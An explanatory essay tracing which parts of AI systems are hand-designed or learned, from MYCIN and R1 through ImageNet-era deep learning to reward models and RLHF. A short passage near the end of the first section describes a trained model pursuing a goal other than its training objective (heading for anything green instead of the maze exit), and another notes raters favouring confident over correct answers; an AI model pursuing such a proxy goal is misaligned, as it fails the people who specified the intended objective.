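# From hand-designed to learned objectives in expert systems, supervised deep learning and reinforcement learning

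## Which parts of an AI system are designed by hand and which are learned?

In machine learning, the objective is the quantity that training tries to raise or lower. It might be the number of messages a spam filter sorts wrongly or the number of games a chess program wins. People have usually written the objective themselves, even for systems that learn almost everything else from data. Over the past decade, developers have also begun to learn the objective from data. Most often, they train one neural network to predict which of two answers people will judge better, then train another to produce answers that the first scores highly. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are the best-known products of this method.

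Learned objectives came late in the history of AI. Expert systems, the commercial AI of the 1980s, reasoned with rules that programmers took from human specialists, and almost nothing in them came from data. Supervised deep learning, which spread through the field in the 2010s, fits large neural networks to examples that each include the desired output. The network learns which features of an image or a sentence to use, but people still choose the formula that scores its answers. Reinforcement learning improves a system by having it try actions and favouring those that score well. The score may come from a rule that someone wrote or from a model fitted to data.

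### Five parts of a system

An AI system can have up to five parts that someone must either design or learn: knowledge or rules, features, a mapping from features to output, an objective, and a procedure that optimises the objective. A medical example from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning* (2016) contains most of them. A simple program recommends for or against caesarean delivery. It never examines the patient. A doctor types in a few facts, such as whether the patient has a scar on the uterus, and each of these facts is a feature, meaning a measured property of the input that the system uses to reach its output. The program multiplies every feature by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

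p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

Here the x's are the features, the w's are the weights, b is a constant, and σ is a fixed curve that converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. This formula is the mapping from features to output. People chose its form, and the weights are learned from records of past patients.

Finding good weights requires an objective. For this kind of model, the usual objective is the average over the records of a penalty, −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is about 0.11 if that probability was 90% and about 2.3 if it was 10%. The optimisation procedure is typically gradient descent, which calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the average penalty, moves all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats.

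Unlike the caesarean program, Cyc, a project that tried to give computers common sense, had a large body of written knowledge. Its staff typed statements about the world into a database in a formal language, and an inference engine drew conclusions from them. Goodfellow and colleagues recount how Cyc failed on a story about a man named Fred shaving in the morning. Its database stated that people have no electrical parts, but because Fred was holding an electric razor, the engine concluded that the entity "FredWhileShaving" had some. Cyc then asked whether Fred was still a person while shaving.

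### A diagram with no box for the objective

Figure 1.5 of the same textbook shows which parts of a system people design and which parts machines learn. It has four flowcharts, each running from input to output, with shading on the boxes that can learn from data. The flowchart for rule-based systems has a single unshaded box between input and output, labelled "hand-designed program". Classic machine learning, which includes the caesarean program, has an unshaded box for hand-designed features and a shaded one for the mapping from features to output. In representation learning, the features box is shaded too. Deep learning has separate boxes for simple features and for further layers of more abstract ones, and every box between input and output is shaded.

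AI systems learn features because people often cannot say what to measure. A program that looks for cars in photographs might use the presence of a wheel as a feature, but Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a wheel is hard to describe in pixel values, because shadows may fall across it, the sun may glare off the metal, or a fender may hide part of it. A deep network trained on labelled photographs learns its own features. Its first layer typically responds to edges, the next to corners and contours, and a later one to whole parts of objects.

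None of the four flowcharts has a box for the objective or the procedure that optimises it, because the figure traces how a finished system turns an input into an output. The objective is used only during training, and a developer could delete it afterwards without changing the system's outputs. People still design parts of a deep learning system, although a reader could easily take the fully shaded column to mean that they do not. Where the same textbook introduces the mathematics, Goodfellow and colleagues describe machine learning as specifying a model, designing a cost function (another name for a loss function) and using a training algorithm to minimise it. The introduction to *Dive into Deep Learning*, another textbook, makes the same division, with the data determining the parameters and "a chosen performance measure" determining which parameters count as good.

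Zhang (2021), in *Problem Learning*, lists the objective separately among six components: problem, representation, model, loss, optimiser and metric. The problem is the task that someone decided was worth solving, and the metric is the measure they use to judge the result. Zhang also notes that even a learned model is partly designed by hand. Training sets the parameters, but researchers mostly design the network's structure themselves, although automated search can now do some of this.

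The loss and the metric are often different formulas. People judge an image classifier by its accuracy but seldom train it on accuracy directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves accuracy unchanged, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. They train it on a smoother loss instead, hoping that reducing this loss will also improve accuracy.

### Loss, reward, policy and value

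A loss function scores a model's output against a target, and lower is better. A reward function scores what a system does, and higher is better. In *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaeger and Geiger (2023) write the loss as L(a*, a), where a is the model's answer and a* is the right answer. They write the reward as R(s, a), where s is the situation, or "state", and a is the action the system takes there.

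The reward formula does not contain the right answer, so people can use a reward without knowing the best action. They don't even need to know the formula for R, as long as someone can measure the score afterwards. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of making computer code run faster. A clock can measure the running time, but no one can compute it mathematically, since it depends on the physical properties of the hardware. Rewards are also more general than supervised losses, because anyone can turn a supervised problem into a reinforcement learning problem by defining a reward that matches the loss.

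The policy is the part of a reinforcement learning system that chooses actions. In a language model, it is the model that writes the text. When a task takes many steps, the aim is to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards along the way. Many methods therefore also train a value function, a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation:

V(s) = the expected sum of future rewards, starting from s and following the current policy

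In chess, for instance, the reward might be 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, and the rules of the game determine which one a finished game earns. The value of a position on move 20 is then the estimated chance of winning from there, which the program has to learn from experience. That estimate can be badly wrong, and the results of actual games correct it.

Classical reinforcement learning takes the reward as given. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 1* includes the reward function in the definition of a problem, along with the possible states, the possible actions and the rules for moving from one state to the next. A board game comes with all of these, but ordinary writing does not. The University of Washington's lecture *RLHF, Alignment* goes through the same list for a language model. The state is the sequence of words so far, the action is the next word, and the transition appends that word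 to the sequence, but the slide has only three question marks for the reward.

In the 2023 talk *Large Language Models (in 2023)*, according to ChatTube's summary, the language model researcher Hyung Won Chung proposed learning the objective function as the next paradigm in AI. Figure 1.5 has no entry for the objective, so this would mean adding a box for it and shading it. The idea fits the computer scientist Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods which exploit growing computing power tend to beat built-in human knowledge. It also addresses a weakness of maximum likelihood, the standard supervised objective, which favours the one answer in the training data even where many others would do. Developers were already training chatbots on learned rewards by 2023, so the forecast was fairly safe.

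The table compares four kinds of system. The entries for reinforcement learning apply to systems whose policy is a deep network, as it now usually is. Earlier reinforcement learning systems often relied on features that people had picked.

| Kind of system | Knowledge and features | Mapping to output | Objective | Optimisation procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system | Designed (rules from specialists) | Designed (inference program) | No training objective | None |
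| Supervised deep learning | Learned | Learned | Designed (loss function) | Designed |
| Reinforcement learning with a given reward | Learned | Learned (policy) | Designed (reward function) | Designed |
| Reinforcement learning with a learned reward | Learned | Learned (policy) | Learned (reward model) | Designed |

"Learned" in the objective column of the last row is a simplification. The main method there is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Gulcehre's lecture *Human-AI Alignment* lays it out, people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, developers fit a reward model to those choices, and training then adjusts the policy to raise the reward model's score. But the quantity that training maximises has another term in it. *Large Language Models: A Mathematical Formulation* (2026) describes an objective that seeks high reward while keeping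 the policy close to a reference model, which is usually the same language model as it stood before this stage. Roughly:

objective = expected reward − β × (distance from the reference model)

A learned objective still contains a good deal of design. The reward, which stands for human preferences, comes from data, but people write the formula for the distance term and choose β, the number that sets how much the distance counts. They also choose the question that the raters answer and the loss function for fitting the reward model.

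### What "learned objective" can mean

The term "learned objective" most often refers to a reward model, a reward function fitted to data. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of the field, describes a common arrangement in which a language model generates outputs, a reward model scores them, and a learning strategy uses the scores. The strategy may be to retrain the language model, in which case the reward model supplies the objective. It may instead be to improve the outputs without changing the language model, in which case the reward model's role is closer to selecting among candidate outputs.

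A reward model is also only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback* (Schulman, 2023) treats the method as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between what people want and what they get. For example, raters may prefer a confident-sounding answer to a correct one, and the reward model may then misjudge the raters' preferences.

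A value function and a learned objective can both be trained networks that output a number for how good something is, but they have different roles in training. A McGill University lecture on RLHF illustrates the difference with two algorithms. PPO, which is widely used, involves four networks. Training updates the policy and the value model, while the reward model and the reference model stay frozen. GRPO, a later algorithm, has no value model and instead compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore drop the value model and still pursue the same objective, but without the reward model or some other source of reward, training would have no objective.

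A value function and a reward model look much alike in tasks that take only one step. Such a task has no later rewards, so the value function just predicts the immediate reward, and a reward model also gives a single score to a single answer. An experiment by Jaeger and Geiger shows how the two still differ. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and set the reward at 1 for naming the right class and 0 otherwise. The network learned to predict the reward for each of the ten possible answers, and the system then gave the answer with the highest prediction. It reached 95.4% accuracy, against 95.1% for the same network trained with the standard supervised loss. The network learned its predictions, but the labels and the 0-or-1 rule had fixed the reward, and therefore the objective, before training began. RLHF has no such rule to consult during training,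 and the policy is instead trained to raise the reward model's output.

A learned loss differs from a learned reward model. Zhang uses "loss learning" for methods that automatically assemble a loss function from basic mathematical operators, in search of one that works better than the hand-made formulas. The task stays the same, and the measure of success normally does too. For example, someone searching for a better image classification loss still compares the candidates by the accuracy of the resulting classifiers, and a person chose accuracy as the measure. With a reward model, the measure of success itself has to be learned from data, because nobody has managed to write it down.

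Some writers on AI safety also use "learned objective" for the goals that a trained model ends up pursuing. These may differ from the objective used to train it, whether that objective was designed by hand or learned. Suppose developers reward a program for reaching the exit of a maze, and the exit is green in every training maze. A program that heads for the exit and one that heads for anything green will earn the same reward throughout training. They will behave differently only in a maze where the exit is another colour.

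## Where was the goal in an expert system?

An expert system had no training objective, so its builders had to put their goals, such as safe prescriptions or a computer that would work once assembled, into the program some other way. The best-documented case is MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University began work on in 1972 to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible.

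### From a question to the evidence

MYCIN's knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules that programmers worked out with specialists in infectious disease. Shortliffe gives a typical example in *Details of the Consultation System*: if an organism is gram-positive on a standard laboratory stain, is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus. MYCIN had 200 rules in 1975 and almost 500 by 1978.

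Every consultation started from one rule, which the team called the goal rule. The rule was that if an organism required treatment, and the program had considered organisms that the cultures may have missed, it should list the drugs that might work and pick the best. To apply this rule, the program first had to establish whether any organism required treatment. It searched for rules that could settle this, and one was that organisms associated with significant disease require treatment. The program then had to determine whether the organism was significant. Another rule was that an organism from a normally sterile part of the body probably is. The program had no rule for determining where a sample came from, so it asked the doctor.

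This procedure, working from a question back to the evidence, is called backward chaining. With it, the program asked only the questions its rules needed, plus a few basic ones that it asked first because doctors were annoyed when it didn't. For laboratory results, the program asked the doctor and used its rules only if the doctor didn't know. For matters of judgement, such as whether an earlier drug had worked, it tried the rules first.

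The goal rule listed the steps of the job. It was not an objective in the sense of a quantity to raise or lower, and other parts of the program defined what "best" meant.

### Certainty factors

Medical evidence is rarely conclusive, so MYCIN attached a certainty factor to each conclusion, from −1 (ruled out) through 0 (no evidence either way) to +1 (certain). The specialist who supplied a rule also supplied its certainty factor. When the program applied the rule, it multiplied the certainty of the least certain condition by the rule's factor. In Shortliffe's example, a rule with a factor of 0.8 had three conditions with certainties of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, so the conclusion received 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

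If two rules supported the same conclusion, with strengths X and Y, the program combined them:

Z = X + Y × (1 − X)

Suppose one rule supports a diagnosis at 0.6 and another at 0.5. The first leaves a gap of 0.4 to certainty, and the second closes half of it, so the combined value is 0.6 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.8. A third rule at 0.5 would bring it to 0.9. The order of the rules makes no difference. Evidence against a diagnosis required a modified formula.

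The result of 0.8 does not mean that the diagnosis is right 80% of the time. Weak evidence also adds up quickly under this formula. Ten rules at 0.1 each give about 0.65, even if several of them rest on nearly the same observation. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter of the MYCIN team's 1984 book, acknowledges this problem but reports that it never became serious for infectious diseases.

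In 1979 two members of the MYCIN team, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper, reran ten meningitis cases after rounding every rule's certainty factor to a coarser scale. When they allowed only 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, the list of likely organisms changed in five cases, but the recommended treatment changed in only one. When they allowed only 0, ½ and 1, the treatment changed in three. One reason the treatment changed less often than the list is that a single drug often works against many organisms. The experiment suggests that MYCIN's advice depended more on which rules people had written than on fine adjustments to their strengths.

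### Preferences without a formula

Part of the goal was in the certainty factors. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that most of them combined the probability of a conclusion with the costs and benefits of acting on it. One rule suggested treating burned patients for *Pseudomonas*, although several other organisms can infect burns. *Pseudomonas* is often fatal and resists most common antibiotics, so the specialists gave it extra weight to make sure the program considered it. A reader of the rule could not tell how much of its single number reflected the danger.

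The choice of drugs came closest to a stated objective. Clancey, in *Details of the Revised Therapy Algorithm*, describes the task as finding the best drug for each likely organism while prescribing as few drugs as possible. These aims often conflict, since four organisms may have four different best drugs. The program first sorted the drugs for each organism into first, second and third choices. It then worked through a fixed list of combinations:

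1. one first-choice drug
2. two first-choice drugs
3. one first-choice and one second-choice drug
4. one first-choice and one third-choice drug

Longer combinations came later in the list. The program recommended the first proposal that covered all the most likely organisms, used no two drugs of the same class and was safe given the patient's allergies, age and any pregnancy. This was optimisation, and the order of the list was the order of preference. But nobody had to decide how much worse it was to add a second drug than to use a second-choice drug, as a formula would have required. Clancey's team avoided "evaluation polynomials", weighted sums like those that Arthur Samuel's checkers program used to score positions, because they wanted judgements that doctors could supply and would recognise.

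The rest of the goal stayed with the people who built the system. Victor Yu, a physician on the team, wrote the rules for meningitis. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints a 1976 message in which a colleague says that when Yu disliked the program's results, he looked for missing information to add rather than adjusting the certainty factors. For the meningitis rules, Yu both judged the error and made the change, as a loss function and gradient descent do in deep learning.

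### Testing the advice on specialists

The team had no formula for good advice, so they had to ask other specialists to judge MYCIN's. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, first published in 1979) reports a blinded test. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, making ten prescriptions per case.

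Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. A prescription counted as acceptable if the specialist considered it equivalent to their own or a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases acceptable to most evaluators, out of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
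|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 44.4 on average (55.5%) | 4.4 on average | 2 among the five |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first with 52 acceptable ratings, and the best faculty member had 50. Ten cases are too few to show that the program was better than a good specialist, but they support the claim that it was comparable on this task. The evaluators also disagreed with each other. In one case, MYCIN and four of the evaluators prescribed penicillin, while the other four added a second drug and judged penicillin alone unacceptable.

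The last column of the table shows the results of a more objective test, whether the treatment would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified. Yu and colleagues did not rely on this test alone because it does not account for the harm of prescribing too much. The patients' own doctors passed in all ten cases, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of them, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

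The study tested prescriptions on paper and did not test whether doctors would accept the program or patients would benefit from it. MYCIN never entered routine clinical use.

### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

An expert system cannot do anything until someone has put specialist knowledge into a form that the program can use. Bennett and Engelmore, in *Experience Using EMYCIN*, call this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built one such system, R1 (later known as XCON), for Digital Equipment Corporation, which let customers choose the parts of their computers almost freely. R1 took an order for a VAX-11/780 computer, added any missing parts and drew diagrams of how everything fitted together.

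R1 had no formula for a good configuration either. McDermott (1980) writes in *R1* that the criterion for a complete configuration "does not reside in any simple test" but depends on knowledge about all the individual components. There were about 420 components, each with around eight relevant properties, and much of what Digital's experts knew about combining them had not been written down. The early program had rules that checked whether each subtask had reached its goal, but McDermott's team deleted about 100 of them when they rewrote R1 in 1980, because a subtask was finished whenever no other rule applied.

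McDermott traces the program's growth in *The Formative Years*. The first version, shown in April 1979, had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. By September it had about 750, so the special cases had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. A rewrite reduced the total to about 500, partly by merging redundant rules, but by December 1980 it had risen to about 850.

Experts could recognise a bad configuration before they could state all of these rules. For two subtasks, they insisted that they had told McDermott everything relevant, but they were wrong. McDermott made more progress by showing them R1's output. When an expert spotted a mistake, the discussion usually brought out the rule that would fix it and several related ones.

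Late in 1979 six experts checked R1's work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Digital then put the program to work and expected it to get at least 90% of orders right. But from May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders. Incorrect or missing rules caused roughly two-fifths of these reports. The rest came from errors in the component database or the input, and from staff who had misunderstood a correct result. Digital set up a group of 12 people to maintain and extend the program.

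The goal also changed. In July 1980 a factory manager complained that R1 was adding missing parts to incomplete orders, even though adding them was one of the main reasons for building it. The factories preferred to assemble what they could and ask the customer about the rest. McDermott and two colleagues at Digital therefore added about 50 rules so that R1 would configure such orders a second time without the extra parts.

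*Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a university teaching page, reports that by 1986 the program had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was saving Digital an estimated $25 million a year. The page adds that the program also needed expensive rewriting.

Cyc had a much larger subject to cover, common sense. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 and expected that once people had entered enough knowledge by hand, the program could learn the rest by reading. It grew to about 30 million assertions and took some $200 million and 2,000 person-years, without reaching that point. Digital could list the components that R1 had to handle and have engineers check its diagrams, but Cyc's staff had no comparable way to tell how much was still missing, because nobody could list the contents of common sense.

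### Learned rules and stated utilities

Some expert systems' rules were learned from data instead of written by people. DENDRAL, an earlier Stanford program, worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometry, which breaks molecules apart and measures the masses of the fragments. Newell, in *Foreword*, calls MYCIN the "granddaddy of expert systems" but adds that the Stanford laboratory gave that place to DENDRAL. In the 1970s, a companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, learned rules for DENDRAL. It searched measurements of compounds with known structures for rules about which bonds break. It started with general rules and made them more specific where that fitted the data better. For one family of steroids, it found rules that the team published in a chemistry journal.

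People still chose the terms in which Meta-DENDRAL could express a rule. They also wrote the score it used to compare rules, which favoured correct predictions and penalised false ones. As in supervised learning, people designed the objective and the program learned the mapping.

Other systems stated their goals in numbers. Decision theory assigns each outcome a utility, a number for how good it is, and recommends the action with the highest expected utility:

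expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × its utility)

Analysts can obtain utilities by asking people to choose between gambles. On a scale where full recovery is 1 and death is 0, permanent hearing loss has a utility of 0.9 for a patient who finds it as acceptable as a 90% chance of full recovery and a 10% chance of death. Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing lymph node diseases, used utilities that an expert pathologist supplied for the consequences of mistaking one disease for another.

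Explicit utilities remove the need to inflate a dangerous organism's certainty factor. If *Pseudomonas* has a 10% probability, the program can use 10% and record the danger separately, as a low utility for leaving the infection untreated. The probabilities in such systems often came from belief networks, which are diagrams of how causes and evidence depend on one another, with probabilities attached. Heckerman and Shortliffe conclude in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks* that these networks overcome many limitations of the certainty factors that Shortliffe had helped to devise.

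Utilities inferred from people's choices between gambles resemble a learned reward, which also comes from people's choices between options. But an analyst had to ask about each kind of outcome in advance, whereas a reward model can score answers that nobody has rated.

### What hand design gave in return

Hand-written rules left a line of reasoning that people could follow. During a MYCIN consultation, a doctor could type RULE to see the rule behind a question, or WHY to explore the whole chain of reasoning that led to it. MYCIN could also explain its prescriptions. In one of Clancey's examples, a user asks why it chose chloramphenicol for *E. coli*. The answer gives four reasons: the drug is a treatment of choice for *E. coli* in meningitis, the organism is sensitive to it, nothing about the patient ruled it out, and it was part of the combination that covered every organism with the fewest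 drugs.

The rules also made local correction possible. When someone added a rule to MYCIN, the program automatically listed it under the question it helped to answer, so nobody had to specify how it related to the other rules. Another hospital could replace Stanford's figures on drug resistance with its own. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) reported that specialists in infectious disease could easily update and correct the system's knowledge. McDermott's team extended R1 to follow special instructions from customers by adding about 100 rules, with almost no changes to the existing ones.

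A correction to one rule could have effects beyond that rule. If three findings each supported a diagnosis, MYCIN's format required three separate rules, and the diagnosis could receive a higher certainty than the specialist intended when a patient had all three findings. In the same year as Shortliffe and colleagues' report, Jan Aikins, another member of the team, wondered in a message to colleagues whether a doctor in Boston could add a meningitis rule without making Yu's system worse. The explanations were also limited. A doctor could find the rule that gave *Pseudomonas* its weight, but only the specialist behind the rule could have explained how much of that weight reflected probability and how much reflected fear of missing a deadly infection.

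## What did supervised deep learning leave for people to design?

MYCIN's specialists could put much of what they knew into words, but hardly anyone can explain how they recognise a dog in a photograph, so programmers could not learn how to automate the task by interviewing experts. Until about 2012, they mostly designed the image features by hand and let the program learn only how to combine them.

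### From designed features to AlexNet

SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) was among the best known of these hand-made features. A SIFT program finds distinctive points in an image and describes the area around each one with 128 numbers. It measures how sharply the brightness changes, and in which direction, at 256 positions around the point. It then divides the area into 16 cells and, for each cell, adds up the changes in each of eight directions.

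A person had thought of a purpose for every step. Brightening the whole image does not change the 128 numbers, because they depend only on differences between pixels. Rescaling them to a fixed length cancels out changes in contrast. The program also caps each number at 0.2 to limit the effect of uneven lighting. SIFT's designer chose that limit by experimenting with photographs of the same objects in different light.

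*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) introduced HOG, a related set of features for finding people in photographs. HOG also counts the directions in which brightness changes, using a grid of overlapping blocks. It clearly outperformed earlier features. The paper examined each stage of the calculation and found, for example, that recording directions finely but positions fairly coarsely improved the results. Training later replaced much of this trial and error.

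Only the last step used learning. A typical choice for that step was a support vector machine. In its simplest form, it computes a weighted sum of the features, as the caesarean program does, but outputs yes or no instead of a probability.

The ImageNet challenge, an annual contest that began in 2010, compared such systems with neural networks. Teams trained their programs on the same set of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could give five answers for each test photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. The figures below for 2015 and 2017 come from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), and the rest come from the organisers' history, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014).

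| Year | Winning entry | Features | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | Designed | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE | Designed | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Learned | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Learned | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Learned | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | Learned | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | Learned | 2.25% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, a deep network with 60 million parameters, at the University of Toronto. Its input was the raw red, green and blue values of the pixels. The runner-up in 2012, from the University of Tokyo, combined hand-made features with a simple learned classifier and had an error rate of 26.2%. The 15.3% that many accounts give for AlexNet was the error rate of an entry that also used extra training images.

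AlexNet also used fast graphics processors and a new training technique, so the ten-point gap can't be credited to learned features alone. Even so, the vast majority of entries in 2013 used deep networks of the same type. A trained person gets about 5% of the photographs wrong. In 2017 the winning program's error rate was less than half of that, and the organisers retired the classification task.

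### Labels, data and architecture

People still had to choose the possible answers, such as "dog", although AlexNet's makers did not have to describe a dog. ImageNet's creators took their categories from WordNet, an existing hierarchy of nouns. The budget allowed only one label per photograph, so a picture of a strawberry and an apple might be labelled only "strawberry". The organisers let a program give five answers so that it would not lose marks for naming the apple as well. For a related task, finding every object in a photograph, they used 200 categories, including counterparts to those of an older contest. They narrowed that contest's "potted plant" to "flower pot" because the people labelling the images had trouble applying the wider category consistently.

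People also chose the photographs. For the object-finding task, the organisers searched the photo site Flickr for phrases such as "kitchenette" and "Australian zoo" to get scenes with several objects.

People also had to design the network's structure and choose how to train it, with little theory to guide them. The University of Cambridge's course notes on deep learning leave the contents of the network to "folk wisdom and magic recipes". The 2013 winners chose their network's structure with the help of a technique for visualising what a network's layers respond to.

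### Average loss and cross-entropy

Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make the average loss over the training examples as low as possible:

average loss = (1/n) × [L(y₁, f(x₁; θ)) + … + L(yₙ, f(xₙ; θ))]

Here each x is an input, each y is its label and f(x; θ) is the network's output. The method does not determine the loss L, and according to the University of Cambridge notes, students are free to invent one that suits the task.

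A network could reach a low average loss by memorising its examples, so developers keep some data aside and test the network on that. They often also add a penalty for large weights. Bengio, Courville and Goodfellow's textbook *Deep learning* shows that a common form of this penalty amounts to assuming, before seeing any data, that the weights are probably close to zero.

For classification, the usual loss is cross-entropy, the −log q penalty from the caesarean program extended to any number of classes. It follows from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the weights that make the observed labels most probable. A second set of University of Cambridge notes derives it as follows:

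1. The network gives each class k a score fₖ. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1: pₖ = exp(fₖ) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).
2. For one example with label y, the model's probability for the observed label is p_y.
3. If the examples are independent, the probability of all the labels together is the product of these numbers.
4. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and does not change which weights are best.
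5. Reversing the sign and dividing by n gives the average of −ln p_y, which training should make as small as possible.

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 to the correct labels of three photographs. Their product is 0.315. The three losses are about 0.11, 0.36 and 0.69, which average 0.39. Any change to the weights that raises the product lowers the average loss.

The derivation makes cross-entropy look less arbitrary, but it depends on a designer's decision to treat each label as a random draw from a list of categories. For a measured quantity, such as petal length, the same notes assume that errors follow a bell curve, and the same reasoning then leads to squared error as the loss. In both cases the designer makes an assumption about how the labels vary, and the derivation doesn't take into account how much harm a mistake would do.

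### When some mistakes are worse than others

Suppose an app identifies mushrooms from photographs, and someone photographs a death cap, which is deadly. The model gives "death cap" a probability of 0.7, so the loss is −ln 0.7 ≈ 0.36. Mistaking the death cap for a destroying angel would do little harm, because that species is also deadly, but mistaking it for an edible field mushroom could kill someone. The loss is 0.36 whichever of the two gets the remaining 0.3, because the formula uses only the probability of the correct class.

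A designer can repair this with a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of every answer for every true class:

| App's answer | Really a death cap | Really a destroying angel | Really a field mushroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death cap | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Destroying angel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Field mushroom | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

Weighting these costs by the model's probabilities separates the two cases. A probability of 0.3 on the destroying angel gives 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, while 0.3 on the field mushroom gives 0.3 × 1,000 = 300. A developer could train the network to reduce this weighted cost. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, prefers to apply the costs after training, by using the model's probabilities to choose the answer with the lowest expected cost. This is decision theory's rule of maximising expected utility, stated in terms of costs.

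If the model gives a new photograph a 98% chance of being a field mushroom and a 2% chance of being a death cap, answering "field mushroom" has an expected penalty of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20, while answering "death cap" has an expected penalty of 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. The app should therefore answer "death cap", even though that is much less likely to be correct. The slides for LMU's *Advanced Machine Learning* make the general point that a less probable class can be the better choice.

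The cost matrix is hard to fill in. Someone had to decide that one poisoning is as bad as 1,000 wasted mushrooms, which is surely too few. But if they had chosen a million, the app would hardly ever call anything edible. MYCIN's team had avoided weighing one harm against another in numbers, and a cost matrix requires it for every pair of classes. Three classes need nine entries, and ImageNet's thousand categories would need a million.

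The ImageNet organisers tried setting the penalty for each error by how far up the hierarchy of categories one had to go to find a group containing both the correct category and the predicted one. Confusing two breeds of dog therefore counted as a smaller error than confusing a dog with a container ship. This rule fills in the whole table of penalties, but it measures similarity rather than harm. A death cap and a field mushroom would be close together in such a hierarchy, so mistaking the first for the second would receive a small penalty even though it could kill someone. The organisers dropped this measure after finding that it ranked the teams in the same order as simpler ones. That was a good reason in a contest, where only the ranking mattered, but it would not be for a classifier used to decide which mushrooms are safe to eat.

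Using a cost matrix also requires reliable probabilities. With the costs above, the app should call something a field mushroom only if the chance that it is deadly is below about 0.1%, so a small error in that estimate can change the answer. Errors can also be very large. In a well-known example reproduced in the University of Cambridge notes, a network labelled a photograph "panda" with a probability of 57.7%, then "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3% after researchers blended in carefully chosen noise at 0.7% opacity.

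### Next-token prediction

Language models use cross-entropy too. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe learning a language model as collecting a large body of text and finding the distribution that makes this text most probable. The simplest method is to count how often each word follows another and divide. Current models use a neural network instead, which predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from all the tokens before it:

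average loss = −(1/T) × sum over t of ln p(token t, given the earlier tokens)

People chose next-token prediction as an objective, though this is easy to forget because the text itself supplies the next token and nobody has to label anything. For some older uses, the objective was close to what people wanted. For example, a speech recogniser choosing between "I saw a van" and "eyes awe of an" needs an estimate of which is more probable in English.

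The probability of the text is only a proxy for what people want from a model that answers questions. One of Gulcehre's slides shows a short algebra problem followed by "A:". A model trained only on next-token prediction answers the problem because an answer usually comes next. According to the slides, such a model will continue a malicious prompt just as naturally.

The problem with the mushrooms is worse here. Suppose the correct text is "take 5 mg" and the model gives "5" a probability of 0.7. The loss is 0.36 whether the remaining 0.3 is on "five" or on "500". A cost matrix for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have 2.5 billion entries, and it would still be inadequate because how harmful a substitution is depends on the context. Writing "500" for "5" is dangerous in a prescription but may not matter in a novel.

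### Does maximum likelihood assume one right answer?

After pretraining a language model on general text, developers usually fine-tune it on instructions paired with good responses. They use the same loss as in pretraining, applied to the responses. In a lecture, Gulcehre presents this as training towards "the single correct answer" for each input, and then asks students what that answer would be in a series of cases.

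The slides for Chung's 2023 talk show three tasks whose correct answers are increasingly hard to specify. The first, 2 + 3, has one answer, 5. The second is to translate "I should have studied instead of watching this movie" into Korean. The slide gives one sentence, though another translator could reasonably have written a different one. The third is to write a letter from Santa Claus telling a five-year-old boy that Santa is not real, gently enough not to break his heart. This slide shows only a thinking-face emoji instead of a target. Thousands of letters would do, and many more would be too blunt or too vague. If the training data has one good letter, maximum likelihood training raises the probability of that letter at the expense of all the others, including equally good ones. According to ChatTube's summary, the talk concluded that maximum likelihood may not be expressive enough to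 teach a model abstract and ambiguous behaviour.

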